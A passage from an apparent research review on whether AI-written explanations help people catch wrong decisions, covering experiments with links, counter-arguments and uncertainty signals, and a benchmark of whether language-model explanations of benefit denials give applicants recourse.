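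Probabilities might help because a reviewer who sees a figure of 55% knows to look more closely at the case, while a model can write an equally smooth paragraph whether or not it has good grounds for its prediction. In earlier work, Marusich and some of the same colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw information about a prediction's uncertainty than when they saw the prediction alone. But the figure is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right. Lane and colleagues warn that GPT-4's percentages in the MIT Solve experiment were not true probabilities, only the model's learned way of expressing certainty.

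Explanations can also draw people away from checking without changing how often they accept advice, so acceptance rates alone would not reveal the problem. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study of people using a prototype that advises on nurses' shift plans. Participants liked the explanations, but these made no significant difference to how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. When given explanations, participants looked more at them and less at the shift plan, where a bad suggestion would have shown.

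### Reasons that people would rather not see

In all these experiments, people were shown the reasons automatically. An official at work may be able to choose whether to open them, and may have a motive not to.

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders who could use an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations showed that the system penalised borrowers for being women or not being white. Participants who saw this were more likely to override the recommendation, even though following it would have made more money. But when participants' own bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the predictions and avoided the explanations.

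Participants seem to have avoided the explanations so they wouldn't discover that their profits came from discrimination, which Chan calls willful ignorance. The avoidance faded when Chan hid the borrowers' demographic details or described the explanations as purely financial, which doesn't fit the idea that participants simply found the explanations tedious.

This is a rare case in which written reasons clearly helped people object to a decision, and the benefit depended on the explanation stating the uncomfortable factor. The loan models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested rarely did so. A lender would have learned nothing about the role of religion from most of the models' explanations.

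People's incentives also affect whether they read an explanation. A caseworker whose manager counts closed cases has little to gain from reading that a refusal depends on a doubtful figure, while the applicant has a strong reason to read it. This is an argument for sending the explanation to both of them.

In a second experiment, Chan removed fairness from the task and looked only at accuracy. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes one case, a loan the AI system had labelled high risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the applicant's employment. Explanations improved decisions when participants could combine them with their own information, but participants didn't foresee this and undervalued the explanations.

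Suppose a loan officer knows that an applicant spent a two-year employment gap finishing a degree. She can't tell from the label "high risk" alone whether this matters. If an accurate explanation gives the gap as the reason, she knows the system marked him down for something she can explain. If the reason is his debts instead, the degree doesn't justify overruling the system.

The mention of the lodger in Ana's letter helps someone who knows the rule or the household for the same reason. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment had no such private knowledge, since they had never met the people whose incomes they were guessing. That may be partly why the explanations helped them so little, and it suggests that experiments with strangers' files understate how much a good explanation can help an applicant.

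### Numbers turned into stories

GPT-4's reasons in the two main experiments were not based on any record of how it had reached its answer. A language model that describes another model's feature attributions, such as SHAP values, at least starts from a record of how much each input counted. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2025) built such narratives, called XAIStories, in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI With Large Language Models*. Some described SHAP values, and others described counterfactuals, which are changes that would have altered the prediction.

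According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, members of the public found the narratives more convincing than the original explanations in 93% of cases for SHAP and 90% for counterfactuals. The researchers also tested understanding, and people who read the SHAP narratives tended to understand the model's reasoning much better than people who saw the raw values.

Yet the narratives did not change how often people's own decisions agreed with the model's, so readers didn't become more obedient. The comparison can't show how either group would have decided with only the prediction, because both had an explanation of some kind. The rate of agreement also doesn't show whether people agreed with the correct predictions. Someone can understand that a model refused a loan because of the repayment period and still not know whether the refusal was a mistake.

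Researchers often grade such narratives as pieces of writing. In Explingo (Zytek and colleagues, 2024), one language model describes SHAP values in prose and a second grades the result for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. The accuracy grade is useful, because Van den Bulck and colleagues found that some models often got the direction of an input's effect wrong. But a narrative could score perfectly on all four criteria without helping anyone find an error in the decision. Using a language model as the reader can't show whether the narrative helps either, since the model lacks an applicant's knowledge of her own life.

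Suppose a clerk enters a requested repayment period as 480 months instead of 48, and the lender's model rejects the application because of it. A narrative explanation could include that the requested period of 480 months was far above the average for approved applicants, or only that the unusually long repayment period counted heavily against the application. Both versions report the SHAP values correctly, and a grader might prefer the second because it is more concise. But the applicant can spot the typing error only from the first, because it gives the number of months.

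## Explanations that carry sources, evidence or counter-arguments

A loan applicant who sees "480 months" in a letter can spot the typing error because she knows what repayment period she asked for. Most readers in the experiments on written reasons had no such knowledge to check the text against. Researchers have since tried adding links, documents, opposing arguments and signals of doubt to model-generated explanations. Some of these additions made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though usually by less than one would hope.

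### Links to outside sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people think aloud while answering factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Each person had three questions, making 48 attempts. Participants accepted ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 attempts where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were slightly more confident about the nine wrong answers than about the 33 right ones (6.15 against 5.97 on a scale of 1 to 7).

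ChatGPT rarely gave sources unless someone asked, so in a second round the researchers suggested follow-up prompts, including a request for sources. Across both rounds, participants gave the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One question was how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they saw the mistake from the sources.

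To measure these effects, the researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. These answers came alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web, and they never learned which answers were right. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

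| Theta's answer came with | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong | Discernment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The figures are negative because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. As a result, the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible than the right ones.

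Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong ones by 4.6. The researchers report no significant difference between the two increases, so this is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

Links lowered agreement with Theta's wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with its right answers by 6.2 points. The 6.2-point increase, taken by itself, could be due to chance. The reliable finding is that the effect of links depended on whether Theta was right (p = 0.002), as it would if links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

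Adding an explanation to the links undid much of the protection, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% back up to 76.9%. It also raised agreement with right answers, so the better design depends on how often the system is right. If these rates held for a system that was right 80% of the time, people would answer about 69% of questions correctly with explanations and links, and about 65% with links alone. Links alone would lead to more correct answers only if the system were right less than about 57% of the time. But a person whose case the system got wrong would be better off if the reader had only the links.

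Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. More worryingly, people who opened a link in these cases still gave the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate.

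### Contradictions that a reader can see

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, so Brazil's share is roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent (p = 0.002).

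The researchers found these contradictions in the text afterwards and did not plant them, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so it is unclear whether a contradiction would have put people off a right answer too. About seven in ten people still followed an answer that the text below it refuted.

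In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave 800 people one case each: an image, a description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning was sound in some cases, and in the others the researchers had deliberately introduced a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. Participants then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

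| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| No planted error | 15.5% |

When the reasoning was missing a step, 39.4% of participants reported an error, but 15.5% reported one when the reasoning was sound, so some of the 39.4% were probably not reacting to the missing step. Participants also had an advantage over ordinary readers because the researchers asked them directly whether something was wrong. Confident wording such as "definitely" or "it is evident that" cut the odds of reporting an error by nearly two-fifths compared with neutral wording, but barely changed people's agreement with the verdict or their trust in the model.

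Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common of the three errors in reasoning that models produce on their own. Ana's letter is missing a step, since it never mentions the lodger rule. Kim and colleagues propose software that highlights contradictions, but it would not highlight anything in the letter.

### Evidence on the same screen

People may open more sources if doing so takes less effort. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence in the same window as a language model's answer. Their 208 participants assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, they saw the model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes that opened to show the documents behind the verdict. They had five minutes to decide whether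 to use the verdict or do more research.

One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim. The third saw only the verdict and percentage, restated in a sentence.

| | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
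| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups could easily be chance. All three showed a discernment of more than 35 points, far above anything in the experiment with Theta. This is consistent with evidence protecting people from wrong answers, but it doesn't establish it, because every group had the evidence. The claims were also different, and people could choose "do more research", which is easier than committing to the opposite answer but may not be an option for an official with a deadline.

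The experiment showed that people will look at evidence if it is close at hand. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. But explanations reduced this checking. Without an explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often seemed enough by itself. Some participants used the explanations and documents together, and one reported finding "errors in the AI's logic" by reading the explanations.

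The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and several participants tried to guess how reliable a document was from its style. Some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. Refusal letters are usually full of figures, so people may also trust them more than they should.

Few people opened the links in the Theta experiment, so Warren and colleagues also suspect that the links worked partly because the sites looked credible. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because credible-looking links should have made wrong answers more convincing, but agreement with wrong answers fell.

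A benefits decision often depends on a calculation rather than a document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and links each figure in its answer to the steps that produced it. If it reports that 31.3% of shoppers left after putting something in their basket, a user can point at the number to see which visitors the software counted, that 67.3% of them added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and that the figure is the difference between the two.

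In two experiments with 90 people each, the researchers compared these links with program code and with no explanation. When every figure was correct, people rated the figures as more accurate with links than with no explanation. When some were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with links than with code or no explanation. The experiments measured ratings, not decisions. The version of the tool built for checking facts also marks wrong figures in red, so its users see the tool's own judgement of the figures as well as links for checking them.

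Still, this kind of link would suit Ana's case. A reader who pointed at "household income of $2,600" would see within about two seconds that $1,700 came from her job and $900 from a lodger. These numbers would come from the software's record, so a language model could not replace them with a more plausible account, although it could link a sentence to the wrong entry. The reader would still have to recognise the mistake.

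### Arguments on both sides

When the hard part is choosing the right rule, a model can present arguments for several possible rules. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, tested this on reports of illegal content. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users report such content, and a report has to explain why the content is illegal. The 450 participants, all in Germany, viewed a mock social media feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and chose the legal provision that each illegal post had broken.

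A third of the participants had a conventional assistant that highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. Another third had an assistant that set out arguments for and against the candidate provisions without highlighting any. The rest had no help. Everyone with an assistant got good help on one of the illegal posts and misleading help on the other.

| Correct provision chosen | Conventional explanation | Arguments for and against |
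|---|---|---|
| When the assistant was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| When the assistant was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

The gain of 28 percentage points is one of the largest in this literature, and it came even though the researchers had given the wrong provision the stronger case on the misleading trials. The arguments helped most with near misses, such as when the assistant favoured the provision on incitement to crime but the post was really hate speech. They helped less when the provision had nothing to do with the post, because people were already better at rejecting such provisions.

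However, the second assistant differed in two ways, because it gave arguments on both sides and also stopped recommending an answer. People may have done better because they weighed the arguments or because they had no highlighted answer to accept. An agency that wanted to add counter-arguments but keep its recommendations would need to know which change worked, though one that followed the advice of Herrewijnen and colleagues would not, since they had recommended making both changes together.

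The for-and-against arguments may also lead to fewer correct reports when the assistant is right. The conventional assistant did better by 4.7 points on these trials. This difference could be chance, but the researchers could not show that the two assistants were equally good. If the difference is real, the conventional assistant would produce more correct reports overall once it was right more than about 86% of the time. People with the for-and-against arguments took a median of 236 seconds on these trials, compared with 204 for those with the conventional assistant.

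Choosing a better provision did not lead people to write better reasons. Trained raters found no reliable difference between the groups in how well participants' own explanations covered the legal elements or argued the case. An official who has to justify a decision in writing would need other help to do it well.

In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had software choose which explanations each participant saw. Participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They had advice from a statistical model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of how each fact, such as education or the type of charge, might have influenced the prediction. In the first experiment, with 284 people, it made no significant difference whether participants saw no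 explanations, all of them at once, or one at a time in random order.

For the second experiment, with 844 people, the researchers used the earlier data to model how each passage changes a reader's mind. Their software first estimated what the person would have decided alone and combined that with the statistical model's prediction, which gave a target decision that was more often right than either. It then scored each passage by how much it would move the reader towards the target:

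score = log (chance of the target decision after reading ÷ chance before reading)

A passage that raised the chance from 40% to 50% would score log 1.25, and one that lowered it would score below zero. The software also looked ahead to the passages it could show next, and stopped when none was likely to help.

Compared with every other way of presenting the advice, this reduced over-reliance on both tasks but did not significantly reduce under-reliance. Accuracy was higher than with the prediction alone on the income task, but the researchers report no significant gain on the reoffending task. Readers also saw fewer passages, about three per case on the income task instead of nearly five.

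However, the software selected passages to move readers toward the answer it had already rated as better, rather than to present both sides. About two-thirds of the passages shown supported the statistical model's prediction when the target matched it, but only 11% to 15% did when the target differed. An agency with a better estimate than its existing software's could instead correct the prediction or tell the official that the two estimates differed.

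Li and colleagues call their method a double-edged sword because someone could set a different target. An agency under pressure to cut spending could make refusal the target, and every passage its officials read might still be true.

### Signals of doubt

An explanation can also show how uncertain the model is. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people who read a model's usual explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's own confidence brought people's estimates closer to its actual accuracy and made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

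An agency could easily make this improvement without asking its staff to read anything more. But it can only reveal mistakes where the model has some uncertainty. A model that never learned the lodger rule may classify $2,600 as over the limit with complete confidence.

People may also follow a confidence score that is unrelated to accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 62.6% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 46.5% of those below it. Paying attention to certainty is normally sensible, but it could not help here because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high and low certainty were equally common among right and wrong verdicts.

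A warning might also concern the system as a whole. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people make simulated parole decisions alone, with an AI system's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the system's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts, and measured how much each person's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points for people deciding alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the charts as well, while overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

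Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the result may come from the unequal numbers of decisions. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The eight decisions made alone covered only four candidates from each group, so one or two lucky guesses could produce a large gap in accuracy between the groups. Someone who was right 60% of the time about both groups would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues report a simulation in which the unequal numbers made no significant difference, but the gaps they observed are close to what chance alone would produce. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that warnings about bias change how people decide.

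### Checking in a benefits office

The most obvious obstacle in a public office is time. In the Theta experiment, people spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. The caseworkers in Los Angeles typically spent less than 40 seconds on each question. The fact-checkers had up to five minutes for each claim, and the researchers controlled how much evidence they had to read. A link to the front page of a long benefits manual would help an official very little, because she would still have to find the rule.

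A chatbot can solve that by quoting the relevant passage, as Gosciak and colleagues propose, but the official then relies on the chatbot to pick the right passage. Its citations can fail in ways that need different remedies. It can invent a regulation, which an official discovers as soon as she looks for it. It can cite a real regulation on another subject, which she notices if she reads the passage. Or it can cite the right regulation but leave out the exception that decides the case. For example, looking up the income limit cited in Ana's letter would only make an official more confident in the refusal.

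The Theta experiment provides little evidence about this last failure, because Kim and colleagues produced the explanations and the links separately. They had ChatGPT argue for the wrong answers and took the links from the search engine Perplexity AI. The linked pages were generally accurate, so they could contradict Theta's answers. A source is a useful check only if it would look different when the decision is wrong. A benefits chatbot would normally choose the answer and the citation together, so if it has overlooked the lodger rule, it will probably cite the income limit, and the citation will agree with the mistake.

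In the fact-checking experiment, explanations cited real documents in support of wrong verdicts. People still used more than a third of those verdicts, even though they could open the documents with one click. Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation could be highly persuasive, and that it may be harder to notice in longer or more complex documents.

One response would be for the software to search separately for reasons to overturn the decision. In Ana's case, it could look for every rule that excludes income from the calculation and quote those rules beside the income limit. This would combine an outside source with an argument against the decision, and the official would have to read a few sentences about lodgers rather than remember that lodgers matter. None of these experiments tested this design. It would also add work to every correct refusal, and an official who sees ten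 irrelevant exceptions a day may stop reading them.

Sekwenz and colleagues suggest showing the extra arguments only in doubtful cases, such as those where the model has low confidence or the user disagrees with it. This would keep most decisions fast. But the arguments helped most when a rule almost fit the case, and a model can have high confidence in such a rule. An office that showed counter-arguments only when the model had low confidence could leave them out when officials most needed them.

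Applicants have more time and a stronger reason to check decisions than officials do, but they may not feel the need. When Theta was wrong, adding an explanation and links hardly changed how often people agreed with it (76.9%, compared with 78.2% for the bare answer). But it raised their average confidence from 4.92 to 5.61 out of 7 and cut the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 25.6%. If people read refusal letters the same way, adding reasons and links to a wrong refusal would hardly change how likely applicants are to believe it, but would make them much less likely to phone the agency with questions.

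## Benefit denials explained with a true reason that does not help

A family in the United States applies for public housing. Its assets are above the limit, and it owns a home it could live in. Either fact bars it under the federal regulation *Restriction on assistance to families based on assets* (eCFR). Gemma-4-12B, a small language model, receives the rules and the application and writes that the family's assets exceed the limit of $100,000. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but the agency refuses it again because it still owns the home.

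Arunkumar V made up the family, but the model really wrote the explanation. It gives a true reason and cites the right regulation, and the software did apply that rule, so the explanation would pass a faithfulness test. Anyone who looked up the regulation would find the limit there. But the family has gone to a lot of trouble for nothing. The fact left out of the explanation may even have been easier to deal with, since the regulation makes an exception for families offering their home for sale.

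### When an explanation gives recourse

When written rules determine the outcome, software can work out exactly whether an explanation gives recourse, meaning it points to a change that would get the applicant approved. Arunkumar V starts from a decision function, which takes all the facts of an application and returns an approval or a denial. The same function can evaluate altered versions of the application, such as one with lower assets.

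A set of facts is sufficient for a denial if the denial would stand however the other facts changed. A reason is a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if it lost any of its facts. The family's excess assets and its home are each sufficient, so they are two separate reasons. A reason can also combine several facts. Under the SNAP rules, an applicant who is in higher education at least half-time is ineligible unless she meets a student exemption, so her studies and her lack of an exemption together make up one reason.

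Goal features are the facts that define what the person is asking for. A student who already has a bachelor's degree cannot get a Pell Grant, a federal grant for undergraduates. She might be able to get a loan, but that would be a different request, so switching to one doesn't count as recourse.

An explanation has recourse validity if some change to the facts it cites, other than goal features, would turn the denial into an approval while all the other facts stay the same. Arunkumar V's Proposition 1 shows when this happens. Provided the request itself doesn't force the denial, an explanation gives recourse exactly when the facts it cites, leaving out those that define the request, include at least one fact from every reason. The housing rules have no goal features, so the proof is easy to follow there:

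1. Suppose the explanation misses a reason completely, as Gemma's missed the home. Only the cited facts may change, so the family keeps the home. Owning it is sufficient for a denial whatever the other facts are, so the agency would refuse the family even if its assets fell to zero. An explanation that misses a reason therefore gives no recourse.
2. Now suppose the explanation includes a fact from every reason, which here means citing both the assets and the home. Imagine that no change to those two facts would get the family in. Then the uncited facts, such as its income and its clean record, would be sufficient for a denial by themselves. Remove the unnecessary ones, and what remains is a reason that the explanation doesn't touch. But the explanation touches every reason, so this is impossible, and some change to the assets and the home must work.

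(Where there are goal features, they stay fixed along with the uncited facts, and the argument is the same.)

Arunkumar V presents this as a known result from formal logic and uses it to predict from the rules alone when a true explanation will fail. When a denial has several reasons, an explanation that gives only one of them can never help if the reasons have no facts in common, but any one of them is enough if they all share a fact.

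### Seven sets of rules

Arunkumar V encoded the eligibility rules for SNAP, public housing and federal student aid, along with four sets of rules that control access to computer systems. Each set is small enough for software to check every possible combination of facts. The SNAP rules allow 3,456 combinations, of which 3,108 lead to a denial, and 2,176 of those denials have two or more reasons. In six of the seven systems, at least 95% of the denials with two or more reasons have no single reason that gives recourse. The exception is a set of permissions for a code-sharing site, where the reasons share a fact about the user's role.

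These counts don't measure how often real applicants face several obstacles. An imaginary applicant with five disqualifying conditions is given the same weight as one with a single condition, though real applicants with five are presumably much rarer. The rules are also simplified. The SNAP version covers only people who live alone, and the housing version reduces all the exceptions for homeowners to a single fact about whether the home counts against the family.

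Arunkumar V drew 60 denials from each system, 30 with several reasons and 30 with one, for a total of 420. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of these denials under various instructions. The standard prompt gave the rules, the request and the decision, and asked for two to four sentences for an audit log, a record of what the system did. Another language model then listed the facts that each explanation presented as reasons, and software checked whether changing those facts could reverse the denial. Arunkumar V also read 200 of the explanations and reached the same verdict in 95% of cases.

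For denials with several reasons, the 11 smallest models gave recourse in 23% to 70% of their explanations. Gemma-4-12B, which wrote the housing explanation, had the highest rate among them. Four mid-sized open models ranged from 44% to 97%, and the five frontier models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, ranged from 92% to 99%. The next table shows the average share of explanations that gave recourse, by the number of reasons for the denial. The middle column covers four open models that reasoned at length before answering.

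| Reasons for the denial | Small open models | Open models with reasoning | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The best models nearly solve the problem except in the most complicated cases. But an agency that wants to keep applicants' records on its own computers, as in the Canadian child-welfare study, may have to use a smaller model. The small models did especially badly on benefits, giving recourse in 41% of the SNAP denials with several reasons and only about 20% of such denials for housing and student aid.

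The last row covers only 34 cases, but the drop appears in every group, so the applicants with the most to fix are the most likely to get an explanation that leaves something out. Extra reasoning effort raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93% on these cases and GPT-6 Luna from 76% to 88%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely improved.

The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, tells lenders that giving more than four reasons for a credit denial is unlikely to help the applicant. That may be sensible for a credit score, where improving one factor can make up for a weakness in another, but it would be poor advice for the benchmark's hardest denials, where an applicant needs to change 4.5 facts on average.

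### Asking whether the reasons are true

Arunkumar V tested three automatic ways to check whether an explanation's reasons are true, which is where an agency would naturally start. One, for example, checked whether the explanation included a reason that appears in the software's record of the decision. The test was whether these checks could distinguish explanations that give recourse from those that don't. On denials with several reasons, when given one explanation of each kind, the checks scored the useful one higher only 48% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

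The same kind of check worked well on denials with a single reason, reaching 93% for the small models, because the true reason is all the applicant needs in those cases. When a denial has several reasons, an explanation can state one of them correctly and still not help the applicant. Of 17,859 explanations that stated at least one true reason in full, 37% gave no recourse. Explanations that fully stated two or more reasons gave recourse 75% of the time, compared with 49% for those that stated one. This difference is partly true by definition, since covering every reason guarantees recourse.

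Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *RGDT-Bench*, where models made the decisions as well as justifying them. In one of their examples, two answers correctly reject a claim. One cites a missed deadline, although a valid waiver had excused it. The other takes the waiver into account and gives the real ground, which is that the policy doesn't cover the claim. Across six models, an average of 40.2% of the correct decisions came with incomplete grounds. The best of 17 existing automatic graders scored 58% at telling complete from incomplete grounds, where guessing would score 50%. A grader the researchers trained for this task scored 69%.

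However, an explanation can give recourse without stating the complete grounds, because one fact from each reason can be enough. Arunkumar V found that 23% of the explanations that gave recourse were incomplete. A complete explanation may also give no recourse if the reasons rest on facts that the applicant can't change.

Arunkumar V then had three language models judge the explanations. Each judge saw the case and the rules, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the stated reasons were true. Each also rated whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts the explanation named. The table shows how often each rating was higher for an explanation that gave recourse than for one that did not.

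| Judge | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 62% | 97% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57% | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56% | 67% |

When asked about truth, the judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5. Asking about acting on the explanations was far more revealing, but only with a judge that could work out the answer. Qwen3.8-27B couldn't do this reliably, and its ratings alone would not have shown that.

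An agency could test its judge by comparing the ratings with an exact calculation, as Arunkumar V did, but an agency that can do the calculation doesn't need the judge. A judge would be most useful for rules that nobody has turned into software, but its mistakes would also be hardest to find there. A supervisor who reviews draft letters could ask herself the same question, though she would have to know every rule that might bar the applicant. No experiment has tested whether people answer it well.

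### What improves the explanations

Arunkumar V tried all the remedies on three of the small models. The table shows how often these models' explanations gave recourse when a denial had several reasons.

| Instructions | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the denial | 40% | 23% | 31% |
| Say exactly what would need to change | 34% | 25% | 29% |
| Name every rule that causes the denial | 79% | 84% | 55% |
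| Explain, given the smallest change that works | 90% | 79% | 58% |
| Explain, given every reason | 98% | 99.7% | 87% |

Asking the models what would need to change made almost no difference, which is surprising because an applicant would ask that question. The models apparently searched for a way past the obstacle they had already identified rather than for other obstacles.

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule. This helped all 14 open models that had given recourse less than 90% of the time, while the frontier models had little room to improve. But it also made the explanations longer and less precise. The small models cited 4.6 facts on average, up from 3.3, and for ten of the 11, a larger share of those facts had no part in the denial. For Gemma-3-12B, that share rose from 10% to 25%. An applicant who trusts such a letter may waste time fixing something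 that was never a problem.

Having the small models write the explanation for the applicant instead of the audit log, with no length limit, raised recourse by an average of 14 percentage points. For the three models in the table, most of the gain came from removing the limit. An agency that requires short letters may therefore be making them less useful.

Reasoning before answering avoids most of the loss of precision but takes more computing. It raised the scores of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. When two of these models both reasoned first and named every rule, they gave recourse in 97% to 98% of cases, and in 84% to 90% of cases with four or more reasons.

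The most effective remedy was to have the software calculate every reason and put the list in the prompt. To do this, an agency must have its rules in a form that software can run and build the part that works out the reasons. Even with the complete list, Llama-3.1-8B failed to give recourse 13% of the time. Ordinary software could print the whole list, so a language model may not be needed. A model could still put the reasons into plain words, and software could check that the model included each one.

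### Explaining rules that the model cannot see

Some agencies may ask a model to explain decisions made by a supplier's system whose rules the model can't access. When Arunkumar V tested Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the open models, without the rules, its recourse rate fell from 97% to 58% overall and from 100% to 15% on housing. The model could presumably infer that a high income disqualifies people from a benefit, but not that owning a suitable home does.

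Without the rules, some small models gave recourse less often and others more often, by up to 29 percentage points, but all became less likely to state a reason that the software had recorded. Gemma-3-12B gave recourse 81% of the time when Arunkumar V asked it to name every reason without showing it the rules. Nearly a third of the facts it cited were unrelated to the denial, so it seems to have named the real reasons partly by listing anything that looked suspicious.

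This shows a weakness in recourse validity as a measure. A letter that listed every fact in the file would score perfectly whenever any change could help, but the applicant would learn nothing from it. Arunkumar V therefore reports the share of cited facts that belong to a real reason alongside the recourse rate. An agency that tracked only the recourse rate would favor models that pad their explanations.

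### Following the advice as written

Recourse validity is also lenient because it requires only that some change to the cited facts would alter the decision. An explanation can pass without saying which change is needed, or even while recommending the wrong one. To see how much this matters, Arunkumar V used a language model to pick out the concrete changes each explanation proposed, then reran the decision with exactly those changes.

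When the three small models were prompted for what would need to change, 81% to 86% of their explanations proposed something usable, but following the advice led to an approval in only 17% to 21%. Even among the explanations with recourse validity, the advice worked 59% to 64% of the time.

Thirteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, also wrote explanations addressed to the applicant. Their advice worked as written in 8% to 56% of the explanations, while 37% to 95% had recourse validity. Some of this gap probably comes from explanations that gave no specific advice, since the prompt asked only for the reasons. Nobody checked the extracted advice by hand, so these figures are less certain than the recourse rates. They still suggest that an agency should test any advice in its decision software before sending it out.

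Sometimes the best advice is not to reapply. Applicants can't change their age or citizenship, and a housing applicant can't undo a conviction that bars her permanently. With such facts held fixed, no change would help in 45% of the SNAP combinations with several reasons for denial and 86% of the housing ones. Arunkumar V didn't measure whether the models told applicants when no change would help.

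### What applicants might do with the reasons

Arunkumar V used six language models, rather than real applicants, as simulated readers of 120 denials and asked them which facts they would change. When the explanation gave one reason, their choices addressed every reason for the denial in 1% to 4% of trials. When it gave all the reasons, the figure ranged from 11% to 96%, depending on the model. The low figure for single-reason explanations was almost inevitable because the models had no information about the other reasons. Real applicants know their own circumstances, so a family that owns a home might think to ask about it.

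The closest evidence from human participants comes from *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos). In its first experiment, 100 participants acted as career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship, and chose courses for them to take before reapplying. The participants saw either a specific set of improvements that would have been enough or a ranked list of the three most important skills. The students' new applications succeeded about equally often, 78.5% of the time with the specific improvements and 77.2% with the list.

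When the recommended courses didn't fit the timetable, participants with the list found shorter plans, averaging 2.47 semesters compared with 2.90 for those given the specific improvements, most of whom simply followed them. So applicants may do better with reasons they can adapt to their own lives than with a single instruction.

The experiment's internship decisions came from a weighted score of four skills, so a student could make up for a weakness in one by improving another. Under the housing rules, owning a home disqualifies an applicant, whatever income they have saved. The experiment therefore can't show how people cope when they face several obstacles that each disqualify them.

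### When the denial itself is wrong

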